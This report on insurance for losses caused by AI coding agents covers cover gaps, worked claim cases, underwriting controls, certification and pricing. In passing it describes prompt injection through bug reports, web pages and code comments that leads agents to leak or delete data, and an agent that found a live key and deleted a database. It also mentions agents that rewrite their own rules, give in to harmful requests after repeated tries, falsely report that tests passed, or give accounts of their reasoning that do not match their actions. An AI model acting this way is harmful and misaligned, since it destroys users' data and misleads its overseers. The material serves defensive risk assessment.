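Sellers of these policies have a practical reason to start with liability cover. A vendor often needs proof of insurance to win a large customer. A small shop gains no similar sales advantage from insuring its own database, and may assume its cyber policy already covers it. First-party cover also exposes the insurer to losses caused by the customer's own poor practices, such as keeping its only backup where the agent can delete it.

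A business can insure its own data better by adding broad system failure and data recovery cover to its cyber policy than by buying a typical AI liability policy. It should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that both types of cover apply when its own AI agent makes the mistake.

### Limits and premiums

In spring 2026, PYMNTS summarised a report by The Information that put the limits of separate AI liability policies at $2 million to $50 million. Annual premiums ranged from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The sellers included Munich Re, Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker.

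These ranges do not show which premium bought which limit, so readers cannot use them to calculate a price per million dollars of cover. They also combine very different customers, who could include both a small firm that uses a chatbot and a vendor whose agents work inside thousands of companies.

| Product | Advertised limit | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Up to $50 million | July 2025 |
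| Armilla | Up to $25 million per company and $5 million per model | November 2026 |
| Vanguard AI | $25 million or more for AI liability, $10 million for cyber and technology | February 2026 |
| Mosaic with aiSure | Up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars | February 2026 |
| Testudo | $9.25 million, from a weak source | March 2026 |

The advertised limit is the most a seller will offer, and many customers will buy less. It may also be an aggregate limit, which caps the total paid for all claims in the policy period. For example, six claims of $5 million each would exceed a $25 million aggregate limit.

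### How much the market says it covers

Leung and colleagues conducted the broadest survey of these products, comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, ordinary policies and exclusions. The threats include insecure AI-generated code, misuse of tools and rogue agents. Three people independently classified each of the 1,430 combinations, using public material available in May 2026, and then discussed their disagreements.

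| Position | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative: the product claims to cover the threat | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent: cover depends on disputed wording | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8% | |

Leung and colleagues call the 52.7% an upper bound because it is based on sellers' public statements. They counted hallucination as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract might contain a condition or exclusion that defeats most claims. They expect the figure would be substantially lower if they required evidence from actual contracts. Armilla's procurement example shows how this could happen, since its page lists agents' mistakes as covered but coverage in the example depends on a measure of accuracy written into the policy.

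Counting the standard ISO exclusions as removing only three threats may inflate the affirmative share further. The researchers acknowledge that a broad reading would remove many more. If those exclusions removed another 27 threats that now have no position, the share would fall to 243/488, or 49.8%.

Leung and colleagues deliberately included 14 products that sell AI cover and gave each combination the same weight, regardless of how many businesses had bought the product, so the 52.7% figure does not measure the share of AI losses that insurers cover. AIUC (44), Coalition (41), Armilla (30) and Testudo (22) account for 137 of the 243 affirmative positions. Munich Re's aiSure, which has been on sale the longest, has only 12, but a narrow promise with a measurable trigger may be more dependable than one that lists many threats.

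The survey's main weakness for users of coding agents is that its threat categories do not separate the customer's own losses from claims by others. A liability policy can count as covering tool misuse even if it would pay nothing when an agent deletes its owner's database. The survey also finds that AI policies mostly do not address attacks that run up a customer's computing bill, and that none explicitly covers employees' use of AI without their company's approval. A developer who secretly installs a coding agent could therefore cause a loss that the company's new AI policy does not cover.

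The same team compared its results with 3,054 reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found little connection between what insurers offer to cover and what goes wrong. Sellers claimed to cover model drift, in which an AI system becomes less accurate as conditions change, in seven products, but none of the incidents involved it. They claimed to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem, in only three. Drift may be underreported because it rarely makes news, so cover for it may still be useful. But the mismatch suggests that sellers have chosen risks they can define and measure rather than those that cause the most incidents.

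### Claims paid

There appears to be no public record of an AI-specific policy paying for damage done by a coding agent. Leung and colleagues found that no seller of AI cover in their survey had published a loss development triangle, a table insurers use to track how the cost of each year's claims grows over time. Armilla and AIUC had been selling policies for less than two years. Munich Re has sold aiSure for longer but does not publish its losses on it.

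Armilla told a Reuters service in October 2025 that it could assess AI risks without years of claims data by estimating the probability that a model would fail (Thaler (2025), in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). Those estimates may help Armilla set a price, but customers can't learn from them how it handles a disputed claim. The three claims on Armilla's product page are illustrative examples, and the customer stories that Armilla and Munich Re publish are mainly about how a guarantee helped to win business.

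Insurers may be willing to pay even though no payments are known. Few businesses have had these policies for long, liability claims can take years to settle, and both sides usually keep settlements private. Without known payments, outsiders cannot compare the premiums insurers collect with the claims they pay, or find out how often insurers reject a claim because an agent's average performance was good enough.

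Trout and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage or require insurers to report AI cover separately, as American regulators have done with cyber insurance. For now, a buyer can ask the seller how many claims it has received under the same policy wording, how many it has paid and why it rejected the rest.

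## Who would pay for one deleted database?

If a coding agent deleted a software firm's database and caused a $1.5 million loss, the firm might bear $250,000 of it or nearly all of it, depending on a few clauses in its insurance policies. A $30,000 liability cap would limit the vendor's share to 2% of the loss. An insurer that pays the firm can pursue the vendor in the firm's place, but the same cap applies.

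### An invented loss

In this invented example, a firm sells booking software to 40 businesses. Its coding agent deletes the live database by mistake, and the service is down for 60 hours.

| Part of the loss | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the data | | $100,000 |
| Lost income | 60 hours × $10,000 | $600,000 |
| Clients' claims | 40 clients × $20,000 | $800,000 |
| Total | | $1,500,000 |

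The firm has paid the vendor $30,000 over the past year, which is also the cap on the vendor's liability. Assume the firm legally owes its clients the full $800,000 and nobody spends anything on lawyers. Beazley defines lost income as the net profit the business would have earned, plus the running costs it still had to pay.

The three cases differ only in the firm's insurance.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
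|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber policy | Requires a security failure | Covers system failure | Requires a security failure |
| Technology liability policy | Excludes AI | Does not mention AI | Excludes AI |
| AI liability policy | None | None | Covers claims by others |
| Insurance for the firm's own $700,000 loss | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Insurance for the clients' $800,000 | $0 | $750,000 | $700,000 |
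| Vendor's payment | Up to $30,000 | Left out | Left out |
| Firm bears | At least $1,470,000 | $250,000 | $800,000 |

### Case A: two policies and no payment

The cyber insurer pays nothing because nobody broke in, and the technology insurer denies the claim under its AI exclusion. The firm bears $1.47 million if the vendor pays its full cap, and $1.5 million if the vendor's terms exclude lost data.

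Cyber policies with this trigger are still on sale. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement*, which law firms can use in 2026, pays for lost income and data recovery only after a security breach, and it covers only data that the firm regularly backs up.

A firm with wording like Oregon's should still claim for what it owes its clients. The endorsement covers liability for a "data breach", which it defines to include the loss of other people's information in the firm's care. The firm could argue that deleted records count as lost. The insurer would probably reply that "loss" means misplacing information, such as when a laptop goes missing.

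The result would be different if an attacker had used hidden instructions on a web page to make the agent delete the database, and the insurer accepted this as a security failure. A cyber policy with Case B's financial terms would then pay $500,000. The firm would bear $970,000 to $1 million, because the technology policy would still exclude the clients' claims.

The firm's contracts with its clients could save it even more. Capping the clients' combined claims at $200,000 would save the firm $600,000 in Case A. It would save the firm nothing in Cases B and C, because the firm would still pay its full retention and the liability insurer would keep the whole saving.

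### Case B: system failure cover and silent AI cover

The cyber policy has a 12-hour waiting period, a $50,000 retention and a $500,000 sublimit for system failures.

| Step | Sum |
|---|---|
| Income lost after the first 12 hours (48 × $10,000) | $480,000 |
| Add the cost of restoring the data | $580,000 |
| Subtract the retention | $530,000 |
| Apply the sublimit | $500,000 |

The technology policy has a $1 million limit and a $50,000 retention, so it pays $750,000. The firm's $250,000 consists of $120,000 lost during the waiting period, $50,000 for each of the two retentions and $30,000 above the sublimit.

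A business may be able to get an 8-hour waiting period for a higher premium or a 24-hour one for a lower premium, according to the British broker Get Indemnity. The shorter period would not help the firm here, because the sublimit would still limit the insurer's payment to $500,000. With a 24-hour period, the insurer would pay $410,000 and the firm would bear $340,000.

Some policies combine the waiting period and the retention. A 2021 policy that Cowbell issued to the town of Canton, Connecticut, defines the waiting period as the greater of a dollar amount and a number of hours. If Case B's policy worked this way, losses in the first 12 hours would use up the retention, but the sublimit would again limit the payment to $500,000.

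The sublimit matters more in a longer outage, because the firm bears the full $10,000 for every hour after the 57th. In a 100-hour outage, the sublimit alone would cost it $430,000. Sublimits vary between insurers. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023) warns that parts of a cyber policy may have lower limits than the policy as a whole. CFC's *Cyber product enhancements* (2025) announced that the insurer had removed a £1 million sublimit on system failure. A specimen policy from Coalition has a $1 million limit, a $2,500 retention and an 8-hour wait for income lost through systems failure. If the deletion qualified, that policy would pay about $517,500 for the lost income alone.

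Case B also assumes that the firm runs its own database. Beazley's 2021 form covers the cost of restoring data after a system failure, but its definition of system failure excludes interruptions of a third party's systems. If a cloud host ran the database, the firm would need Beazley's separate cover for suppliers, which pays for lost income but not for data recovery. With the same waiting period and retention, that cover would pay at most $430,000, leaving the firm to bear at least $320,000. If the insurer denied that the host's systems had failed, the firm would bear the full $750,000.

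Coverage can also depend on who made the mistake. Corvus limits "administrative error" to errors by employees and senior officers, and it requires employees to be natural persons, so an agent's own mistake does not qualify. The firm would do better to argue that a developer made the error by giving the agent the password to the live database.

The technology insurer's payment is the less secure of the two, because the insurer could add an AI exclusion at the next renewal. The firm would then bear $1 million. An endorsement that expressly covers AI could also leave the firm worse off than a policy that doesn't mention AI, because the endorsement may set a lower limit for AI claims. Infosecurity Magazine warns that insurance with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. If the technology policy had an AI sublimit in the same proportion, it would pay $100,000 and the firm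 would bear the other $900,000.

### Case C: adding an AI liability policy

In this case, the firm has the two policies from Case A plus an AI liability policy with a $1 million limit and a $100,000 retention. The AI insurer pays $700,000 of the clients' claims. The firm bears the $100,000 retention and all $700,000 of its own loss.

Compared with Case A, the AI policy saves the firm $700,000, while Case B's system failure cover alone would save it $500,000. But if the clients claimed less than $600,000, the system failure cover would save more. A firm with both would bear $300,000.

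Case C assumes that the AI policy covers only claims by others. If it also covered the firm's own losses under the same limit and retention, it would pay its full $1 million and the firm would bear $500,000. If the policy paid only when the agent's average accuracy fell, one deletion might not qualify, and the firm would be in the same position as in Case A but would also have paid an extra premium.

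### One claim or forty?

Cases B and C treat the 40 clients' demands as a single claim with one retention. If each demand counted separately, every $20,000 claim would fall below the retention and the liability insurer would pay nothing. The firm would bear $1 million in Case B and $1.5 million in Case C.

Policies usually prevent this with an aggregation clause, which combines related claims. Trout and colleagues call these clauses "famously fraught" and note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. A single deletion should be an easy case. It would be harder to decide whether ten faults that the same agent wrote into ten clients' apps are related, so Trout and colleagues suggest that policies state when AI losses count as one.

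The insurer's share also depends on the kind of compensation. Corvus's wording does not cover refunds of the firm's fees. If such refunds made up $200,000 of the clients' $800,000, an insurer using that wording would pay $550,000 in Case B, and the firm would bear $450,000.

Lawyers' fees also reduce the limit under the Corvus policy. In Case B, the $1 million limit leaves $250,000 for defence costs after the clients' claims, and the firm would pay anything beyond that.

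### Subrogation: pursuing the vendor

In subrogation, an insurer that has paid a claim takes over the insured's right to sue the vendor, or "stands in the insured's shoes", as the law firm HeplerBroom puts it. The vendor's cap still applies because it limits the claim, whoever brings it. In Case B, the insurers have paid $1.25 million, but the contract claim they take over is worth at most $30,000. Any other restrictions in the contract also bind them, such as an exclusion of lost data, a short deadline for suing or a duty to go to arbitration.

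The firm and its insurers may then disagree over who gets the $30,000. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that some policies state clearly who is paid first and others do not. If the insured firm were paid first, its loss in Case B would fall to $220,000. If the insurers were paid first, its loss would stay at $250,000. If they shared the money in proportion to their losses, the firm would get $5,000.

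A single $30,000 claim is hardly worth a lawsuit, but an insurer may be able to combine many. *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc.* (2026) concerned a 2020 ransomware attack on Blackbaud, which stored donor records for charities and schools. Insurers had paid 97 of Blackbaud's customers more than $2.1 million in total, and sued Blackbaud to get the money back. Travelers also sought the $550,000 that some of its policyholders had paid in deductibles. A lower court dismissed the case because the insurers had not set out each customer's claim separately. The Delaware Supreme Court revived it because the customers had the same contract and complained of the same failures.

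The ruling did not remove any cap. The court remarked that Blackbaud could still ask for judgment on losses that its contracts capped or did not cover. Even so, *Del. Blackbaud Ruling Signals A New Era For Cyberinsurance* (Teppler and Davis, 2026) argues that the cost of handing over evidence could push vendors to settle. That pressure is weak when a vendor can end the dispute by paying $30,000. But if a faulty update to a coding agent damaged 97 customers, each with a $30,000 cap, their combined claims could reach $2.91 million. The insurers would have to show that the losses had a common cause, which separate deletions at different firms may not have. An arbitration clause could also keep the insurers out of court.

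Insurers will find it harder to recover money from a model provider that supplies the vendor. Claims Journal (2026) describes a similar chain in *Axis v. Barracuda*. Zoll, a medical company, bought email services from Fusion, which used Barracuda's archiving technology. After a breach at Barracuda exposed data on Zoll's customers, Fusion's insurer took over Zoll's and Fusion's claims against Barracuda. A US appeals court rejected Zoll's claim in November 2025, partly because Zoll had no contract with Barracuda. Fusion had one, but its claim failed because it had not included a required term limiting Barracuda's liability. A firm that uses Cursor with another company's model could be in Zoll's position, although other courts may not follow this decision.

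If a court lifted the vendor's cap for gross negligence, the insurers in Case B could try to recover their full $1.25 million and the firm its $250,000. A waiver of subrogation, in which the customer gives up claims for insured losses, could stop the insurers because they would have no claim to take over. Barclay Damon's *Abacus Highlights Significance Of Waiver Of Subrogation Clauses* (2012) describes a bank that sued two security companies after a theft. Both had capped their liability at $250, but only Diebold's contract included a waiver. New York's highest court let the bank pursue the other company for gross negligence and dismissed its claims against Diebold.

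Teppler and Davis expect software vendors to press for such waivers. Diebold's waiver required the bank to buy insurance and "look solely to its insurer" for its loss. In Case A, a software firm that had accepted the same wording might not recover even the vendor's $30,000.

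## What do underwriters ask for, and how do they set the price?

Underwriters ask what an agent can do without a person's approval, which systems it can reach and how quickly the business could recover from a mistake. They estimate the cost of claims from the likely size and number of incidents, then adjust that estimate for the customer's safeguards and for the chance that one failure affects many customers at once. They have almost no claims data on coding agents, so the price depends heavily on tests and judgement.

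### The questions

No insurer appears to have published an application form for AI agents. The most detailed public list of questions comes from Trout and colleagues, who say underwriters should ask whether the agent only recommends actions or also carries them out, how closely people oversee it, how open-ended its tasks are, and whether it works with other agents. A coding agent looks risky on most of these points because it runs commands itself and accepts almost any instruction.

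The next items on the list are safeguards. An applicant would describe its version control, its limits on how fast the agent can act, its access settings and its tools for monitoring the agent. It would also provide evidence that it can roll back changes, logs of tests and past incidents, and an incident response plan.

Trout and colleagues think that some of the most useful information concerns people. An underwriter can ask who is in charge of AI risk, what powers that person has and whether they can explain the agent's main safeguards. One suggested check is whether they know the "rule of two", under which an agent may have at most two of these three abilities:

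- reading material from untrusted sources
- seeing private data
- communicating with outsiders or making important internal changes

A coding agent that reads public bug reports, works on private code and deploys to a live website has all three abilities. An attacker could hide an instruction in a bug report and use the agent to steal or destroy data. Removing any one ability prevents this attack. The rule does much less to prevent ordinary mistakes, because an agent needs only the ability to make changes to delete a database by accident.

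### Controls for a coding agent

The list covers all kinds of AI agents, from customer-service bots to trading systems. The table turns it into controls for coding agents, with suggested evidence that an underwriter could request.

| Question | Control for a coding agent | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How much can it do alone? | A person must approve destructive commands | A test deletion that the system stopped, and the share of requests that reviewers refuse |
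| Which systems can it reach? | Test and live systems have separate accounts and databases | A failed attempt to reach the live database from the test system |
| What do its credentials allow? | Each password or key covers only the current task and soon expires | A list of every key within the agent's reach and what it permits |
| Who controls changes? | A named person approves each release | Release records |
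| Can the business undo a mistake? | Backups sit in an account the agent cannot enter | A recent, timed restoration |
| Can it reconstruct an incident? | The agent cannot edit or delete its own logs | The log of a real session |
| Who responds? | Someone on call can cut off the agent's access | A timed drill |

Separating test and live systems would have prevented the deletions in the accident that Wang and colleagues recreated, where the tests and the live site shared a database. But separation achieves little if the agent can find a key to the live system, as it did at PocketOS. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, an attacker who takes over an agent that has a developer's full permissions and approves its own actions automatically could do as much damage as one who takes over the developer's computer.

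OWASP also warns that an agent can change the rules files that guide its later work. An underwriter should therefore give more weight to an access key without delete permission than to a written instruction not to delete.

Approval rules need the same scrutiny. GitLab, a code-hosting company, lets administrators choose whether each of an agent's tools runs freely, needs a person's approval or is blocked. Tools that write or delete need approval by default, according to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*. But GitLab does not enforce these rules when the agent works in an automated build-and-release pipeline. A company could therefore truthfully tell its insurer that agents need approval to delete things, even though the agents in its pipeline, which are closest to its live system, can do so without approval.

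People can also approve requests without reading them. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask how often reviewers override the agent. A developer who has approved all 1,000 of an agent's requests has probably stopped reading them, though the agent may simply be very good.

Unlike the other main controls, backups reduce the cost of an accident rather than its likelihood. The booking firm in the earlier example lost $10,000 for each of the 60 hours it was offline. If it could have restored its database in four hours, it would have lost $40,000 in income instead of $600,000. The AI underwriting questions in Trout and colleagues' list do not mention backups by name, although cyber insurers already give discounts for good ones. I would ask about backups first when underwriting coding agents.

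### Checking the answers

A questionnaire is cheap, and underwriters can use it to reject an obviously bad risk in minutes. But applicants often answer incorrectly, either because they misunderstand the question or because they want a lower price. Yes-or-no answers also leave out exceptions like GitLab's pipelines.

Underwriters may be too trusting as well. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the respondents, almost all of them underwriters in the Lloyd's market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, and underwriters may have chosen better-run customers, so the gap is suggestive but not conclusive.

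An outside auditor checks the answers against documents and settings. The auditor can confirm that the backups exist, that the agent's key cannot open them, and that someone has recently restored data from them. But the auditor cannot learn from these records how the agent behaves when a task goes wrong.

A performance evaluation measures that behaviour under normal conditions by giving the agent realistic tasks many times and counting the failures. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes one such test, UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues built from 2,208 variations of vague instructions about running software. For example, an agent told to restart "the failing service" might restart all three services that fit the description. In runs where agents acted, they crossed at least one operational boundary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time.

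An insurer could not use that figure as an accident rate, because the researchers made the instructions vague on purpose and restarting an extra service may do no harm. The result is more useful for comparing agents, or for testing whether an approval rule stops bad guesses before they reach a live system. To estimate how often a particular customer will have a claim, the tester would need to copy that customer's tasks, permissions and safeguards.

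Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail. A red team might hide instructions in a code comment and see whether the agent leaks a password or wipes a database. The results help an underwriter estimate the worst plausible loss. If the testers fully control the agent and still cannot reach the backups, the insurer can reasonably expect a shorter outage. If they never take control, the insurer learns only that these testers failed with the time and access they had. Trout and colleagues note that an agent may refuse a harmful request at first and give in by the tenth attempt.

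Testers can also introduce faults into a group of agents on purpose, which engineers call chaos testing. For example, they might make one agent falsely report that all tests passed, then check whether a second agent deploys the broken code.

All of these methods go out of date quickly. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, lists changes that should prompt a new assessment. They include a new model version, different instructions, extra tools, wider permissions and a change in who must approve an action, and a developer can make several of them in an afternoon.

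Trout and colleagues expect insurers to deal with this by getting data from model providers and cloud hosts. The data could show which model a customer uses, how often its agents run high-impact commands and whether people still approve those commands. Customers will worry that an insurer could use the same data to reject a claim. The provider also has a conflict of interest, because after an accident it might supply evidence to an insurer that wants to sue it.

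### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 combines an audit of the company with repeated tests of its agent. The version from January 2026 has 49 requirements, according to LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, which reproduces the list. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Several are directly relevant to code:

| Requirement | What the company must do |
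|---|---|
| B006 | Restrict the agent's access and actions to what its purpose requires |
| C002 | Test the system before any change that needs formal approval |
| C006 | Stop security flaws in the agent's output from causing harm |
| D003 | Prevent the agent from using tools for unauthorised actions |
| D004 | Have qualified outsiders test its use of tools at least every three months |
| E004 | Name a person accountable for each change that needs approval |
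| E015 | Keep logs that allow people to investigate incidents |

None of the 49 requirements mentions backups, rollback or the separation of test and live systems, although the detailed controls under them could cover these. The required failure plans cover security breaches, harmful outputs and hallucinations. If an agent uses a valid password to delete a database, the incident does not clearly fit any of these categories.

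Certification does not always require human approval. In an example about payments, AIUC treats limits on an agent's tools and records of tool use as the standard evidence, and approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control. A customer therefore cannot assume that a certified agent will ask before deleting something.

At least two makers of coding agents, Lovable and Cursor, have earned the AIUC-1 certificate. *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* (Moras) reports that Cursor passed two rounds of tests covering several thousand scenarios, some of which checked whether the agent would run unsafe commands or delete data. Cursor must repeat the tests at least quarterly and go through a full audit every year.

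The testers used a configuration meant to represent a large company's. It included Cursor's rules, its hooks (programs that check the agent's actions) and a feature that reviews risky commands before they run. A small firm that switches these off is using a different system from the one that passed. AIUC points out that a provider's certificate does not show that a customer has set up its own system properly. The certificate does not change the contract either, so Anysphere's terms still make customers bear the risks of code that runs automatically.

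Several organisations take part in a certification. The audit firm Schellman reviewed Cursor's controls, and BSI, the British standards body, offers the same kind of audit through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, runs the recurring tests, decides whether to issue the certificate, and arranges insurance for the agents that pass.

This gives AIUC a reason to certify many vendors, but also a reason to be strict, since claims on certified agents would damage its insurance business. AIUC has more reason to be strict if it bears more of each loss. The insurers behind its policies pay most or all of the claims, so they have good reason to ask for the detailed test results as well as the certificate.

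### ISO 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from NIST, the American government's standards institute. The comparison below follows Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for AIUC. They disclose this conflict, and their co-authors take no position on whether AIUC-1 is better than its rivals.

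| | AIUC-1 | ISO 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI agents that businesses use | Management of any machine-learning system | Risks of any machine-learning system |
| Certificate | Yes | Yes | No, the framework is voluntary |
| Minimum test scores | Yes | No, though it requires testing | No, though it recommends testing |
| Technical instructions | Detailed | Few or none | Suggestions |
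| Revision | Every quarter | Probably every five years | Every few years |

Minimum scores matter because a safeguard can exist and still work badly. Trout and colleagues compare requiring them to measuring a car's stopping distance rather than checking that it has brakes. For a coding agent, the better measure is how many forbidden deletions got through in a test. ISO 42001 leaves technical choices to the company, so two companies could both be certified even if only one keeps its agent away from live systems.

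Frequent revision keeps AIUC-1 closer to current technology but makes certificates harder to compare. An agent that passed in January met different requirements from one that passed in July, so an underwriter needs to know which version each agent was certified under.

The NIST framework could matter most in court. Trout and colleagues expect American judges to consult it when they decide whether a company took reasonable care, as they already do with NIST's cybersecurity framework. A liability insurer may therefore want its customers to follow it even though nobody can certify them. NIST is also writing more specific security controls for AI agents, which it expects to publish between late 2026 and 2027, according to *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). One would limit an agent to the access it needs for each task.

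### The pricing formula

Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of an incident. Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use. Multiplying it by exposure, the amount of use in a year, gives the expected number of incidents a year. The system factor depends on the quality of the customer's controls. The sector factor depends on the type of business, because the same mistake usually costs more at a bank than in a shop's stockroom. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for the risk that many customers claim at once.

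The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms each expect 0.2 incidents a year, or one every five years, at an average cost of $200,000 per incident. Both have a sector factor of 1. One firm has good controls and a system factor of 0.75, while the other has poor controls and a system factor of 1.25.

| Step | Good controls | Poor controls |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss ($200,000 × 0.2) | $40,000 | $40,000 |
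| Multiply by the system factor | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Multiply by the sector factor of 1 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Multiply by the accumulation loading of 1.2 | $36,000 | $60,000 |
| Divide by 0.8 for a 20% margin | **$45,000** | **$75,000** |

The insurer divides by 0.8 because the margin is 20% of the premium, or $9,000 of the $45,000. The formula has no separate term for staff costs or brokers' commissions, so the margin would have to cover those too.

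The firm with good controls pays 40% less. That matches the largest difference Trout and colleagues found in nuclear insurance and exceeds cyber insurers' discounts for good security, which reach about 25%. A saving of $30,000 a year could pay for separate databases and better backups. It also gives the firm a reason to exaggerate its controls, so the insurer has to check them.

Trout and colleagues do not give values for the factors. The insurer can estimate severity from similar accidents that did not involve AI, because restoring a database costs about the same whoever deleted it. Probability is much harder to estimate. If the firm runs 2,000 agent sessions a year, 0.2 incidents a year is one incident per 10,000 sessions.

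If a tester runs n independent sessions and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean sessions, the rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean two incidents a year and a premium of $450,000 instead of $45,000. Ruling out a rate worse than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean sessions that resemble the customer's real work. Tests of a few thousand scenarios can reveal a dangerous agent, but they cannot by themselves justify the $45,000 premium.

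Usage can change the price more than controls do. If the firm with good controls tripled its sessions to 6,000 during the year, the formula would give a premium of $135,000. An insurer that had based its price on the firm's revenue would not notice the extra use. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to measure AI use directly, as some motor insurers measure driving.

An insurer using the formula can also misprice a policy by counting the same control twice. Suppose good backups cut the average incident from $200,000 to $50,000. That change in severity alone would lower the premium from $45,000 to $11,250. If the backups were also the reason for the system factor of 0.75, the insurer would have to remove that discount.

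An average can also hide rare disasters. If 95% of incidents cost $50,000 and the other 5% cost $3.05 million, the average is $200,000. But under a policy with a $1 million limit, the insurer would pay an average of only $97,500 per incident. The premium would drop to about $22,000, and the customer would bear $2.05 million of each disaster.

### When one failure hits many policyholders

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with 0.2 expected incidents a year, an average loss of $200,000 per incident and a system factor of 1. The formula gives a premium of $60,000 each, or $60 million in total. The insurer should expect about 200 incidents a year. If they are independent, the number should fall between 172 and 228 in 95% of years, so claims would cost between $34 million and $46 million.

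Now suppose every customer uses the same coding agent, and the only danger is a faulty update that arrives once every five years on average and makes the agent delete all their databases. Each customer's expected loss is the same as before, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $200 million in a bad one, more than three times its annual premiums. Selling more policies would not help, because a bad year with 10,000 customers would cost $2 billion.

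Real failures would be less uniform, because some customers delay updates and others have safeguards that still work. But the market is concentrated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the AI model access that businesses buy through APIs, according to Trout and colleagues. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing that agents depend on. A popular coding agent can also concentrate risk, since its vendor could send every customer a faulty permission system without changing the model.

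Leung and colleagues think the only new obstacle to insuring AI is dependence on a few model providers. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who warned the Financial Times of "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from a provider's mistake. Kalinich is one of Trout's co-authors, so the two papers are not entirely independent on this point.

An update can cause damage without containing an obvious bug. In 2025, OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had become too flattering. Similarly, if a provider trained a coding agent to finish tasks with fewer interruptions, the agent might score better on most work but also stop asking before it deleted things.

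Some features of the market reduce the danger. Providers offer several models that fail in different ways, many developers keep a second provider ready, and problems can disappear quickly when companies update their software every few weeks. But a second provider helps most when the first goes offline. It doesn't help a customer whose agent keeps running and deletes the database before anyone notices a fault.

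Trout and colleagues judge this risk low or manageable for now but expect it to grow quickly. No known fault in a shared model has yet caused a major insured loss. Insurers currently protect themselves by capping coverage at tens of millions of dollars per policy and excluding some failures of model providers. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to keep excluding these failures until they can model them.

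### Why an upstream exclusion needs logs

Suppose a customer's coding agent deletes a live database the day after the provider updates its model. The insurer's policy excludes losses caused by failures of the underlying model, and the insurer blames the update. The customer says its own developer left an access key with broad permissions in a test folder, an ordinary mistake that the policy covers.

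A claims adjuster could test whether a model update caused the damage by giving the old and new models the same task many times. If the old model deleted the database in 2 of 100 runs and the new one in 40, the update was probably the cause. If both deleted it in 40 runs, the cause was more likely the customer's set-up or a weakness the old model already had. Trout and colleagues also suggest running the model without the vendor's surrounding software, and checking whether the vendor's or customer's instructions had put unreasonable pressure on it.

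The adjuster can do this only with a record of the original session, and any logs stored on the deleted system would be gone. AIUC recommends keeping the agent's inputs and outputs, each command and its result, the permissions it used and any approval or override by a person. The record also has to identify the model version. If the agent read a web page that has since changed, the adjuster needs a copy of the page as it was at the time.

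AIUC advises against relying on the model's own account of its reasoning, because this may not match what actually produced the action.

Even with complete logs, it may be unclear who was at fault. In the accident that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, an adjuster who reran only the original task would have seen the model fail again and again and might have blamed the provider. Only the control sessions, which used a temporary database, showed how much the customer's set-up mattered.

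Without this evidence, Trout and colleagues call the exclusion "effectively unenforceable". The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing logs should help the customer. But insurers can make keeping logs a condition of cover. A customer that failed to keep them could then lose a claim even if the model had worked perfectly.

The wording of a "model failure" exclusion could cause a bigger problem than the evidence. Almost any mistake by a coding agent involves a poor decision by its model, so excluding every model failure could remove most of what the customer wanted to insure. A fairer exclusion would apply only when the same fault in a model harmed many of the provider's customers.

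## Have insurers' requirements made earlier technologies safer?

Insurers helped make electrical goods and cars safer, mainly by paying for tests that other people then acted on. Deaths from anaesthesia also fell sharply, but most of the fall seems to have come before insurers began pooling their claims. In cyber insurance, the closest precedent for AI agents, some controls that insurers require probably work, but nobody has shown that the requirements reduced losses across the economy.

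The usual account of these cases comes from people, including Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to do the same for AI. In each case, law, technology or customers' preferences were also changing.

### Electrical goods

In 1893, insurers sent an electrician named William Merrill to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. A year later, property insurers backed the creation of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote fire-safety standards, tested products and certified those that passed.

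Insurers treated the UL mark as a sign that a product was insurable, and retailers and wholesale buyers began to look for it, though no law required it. Electrical codes later gave some of UL's standards legal force. The National Fire Protection Association, another non-profit that insurers had formed, drafted those codes.

It is hard to say how many fires this prevented, because there appear to be no early figures comparing buildings that used certified equipment with similar buildings that did not. Trout and colleagues instead cite a modern device, the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when damaged wiring sparks. UL published a standard for it in 1996, and the American electrical code required it from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

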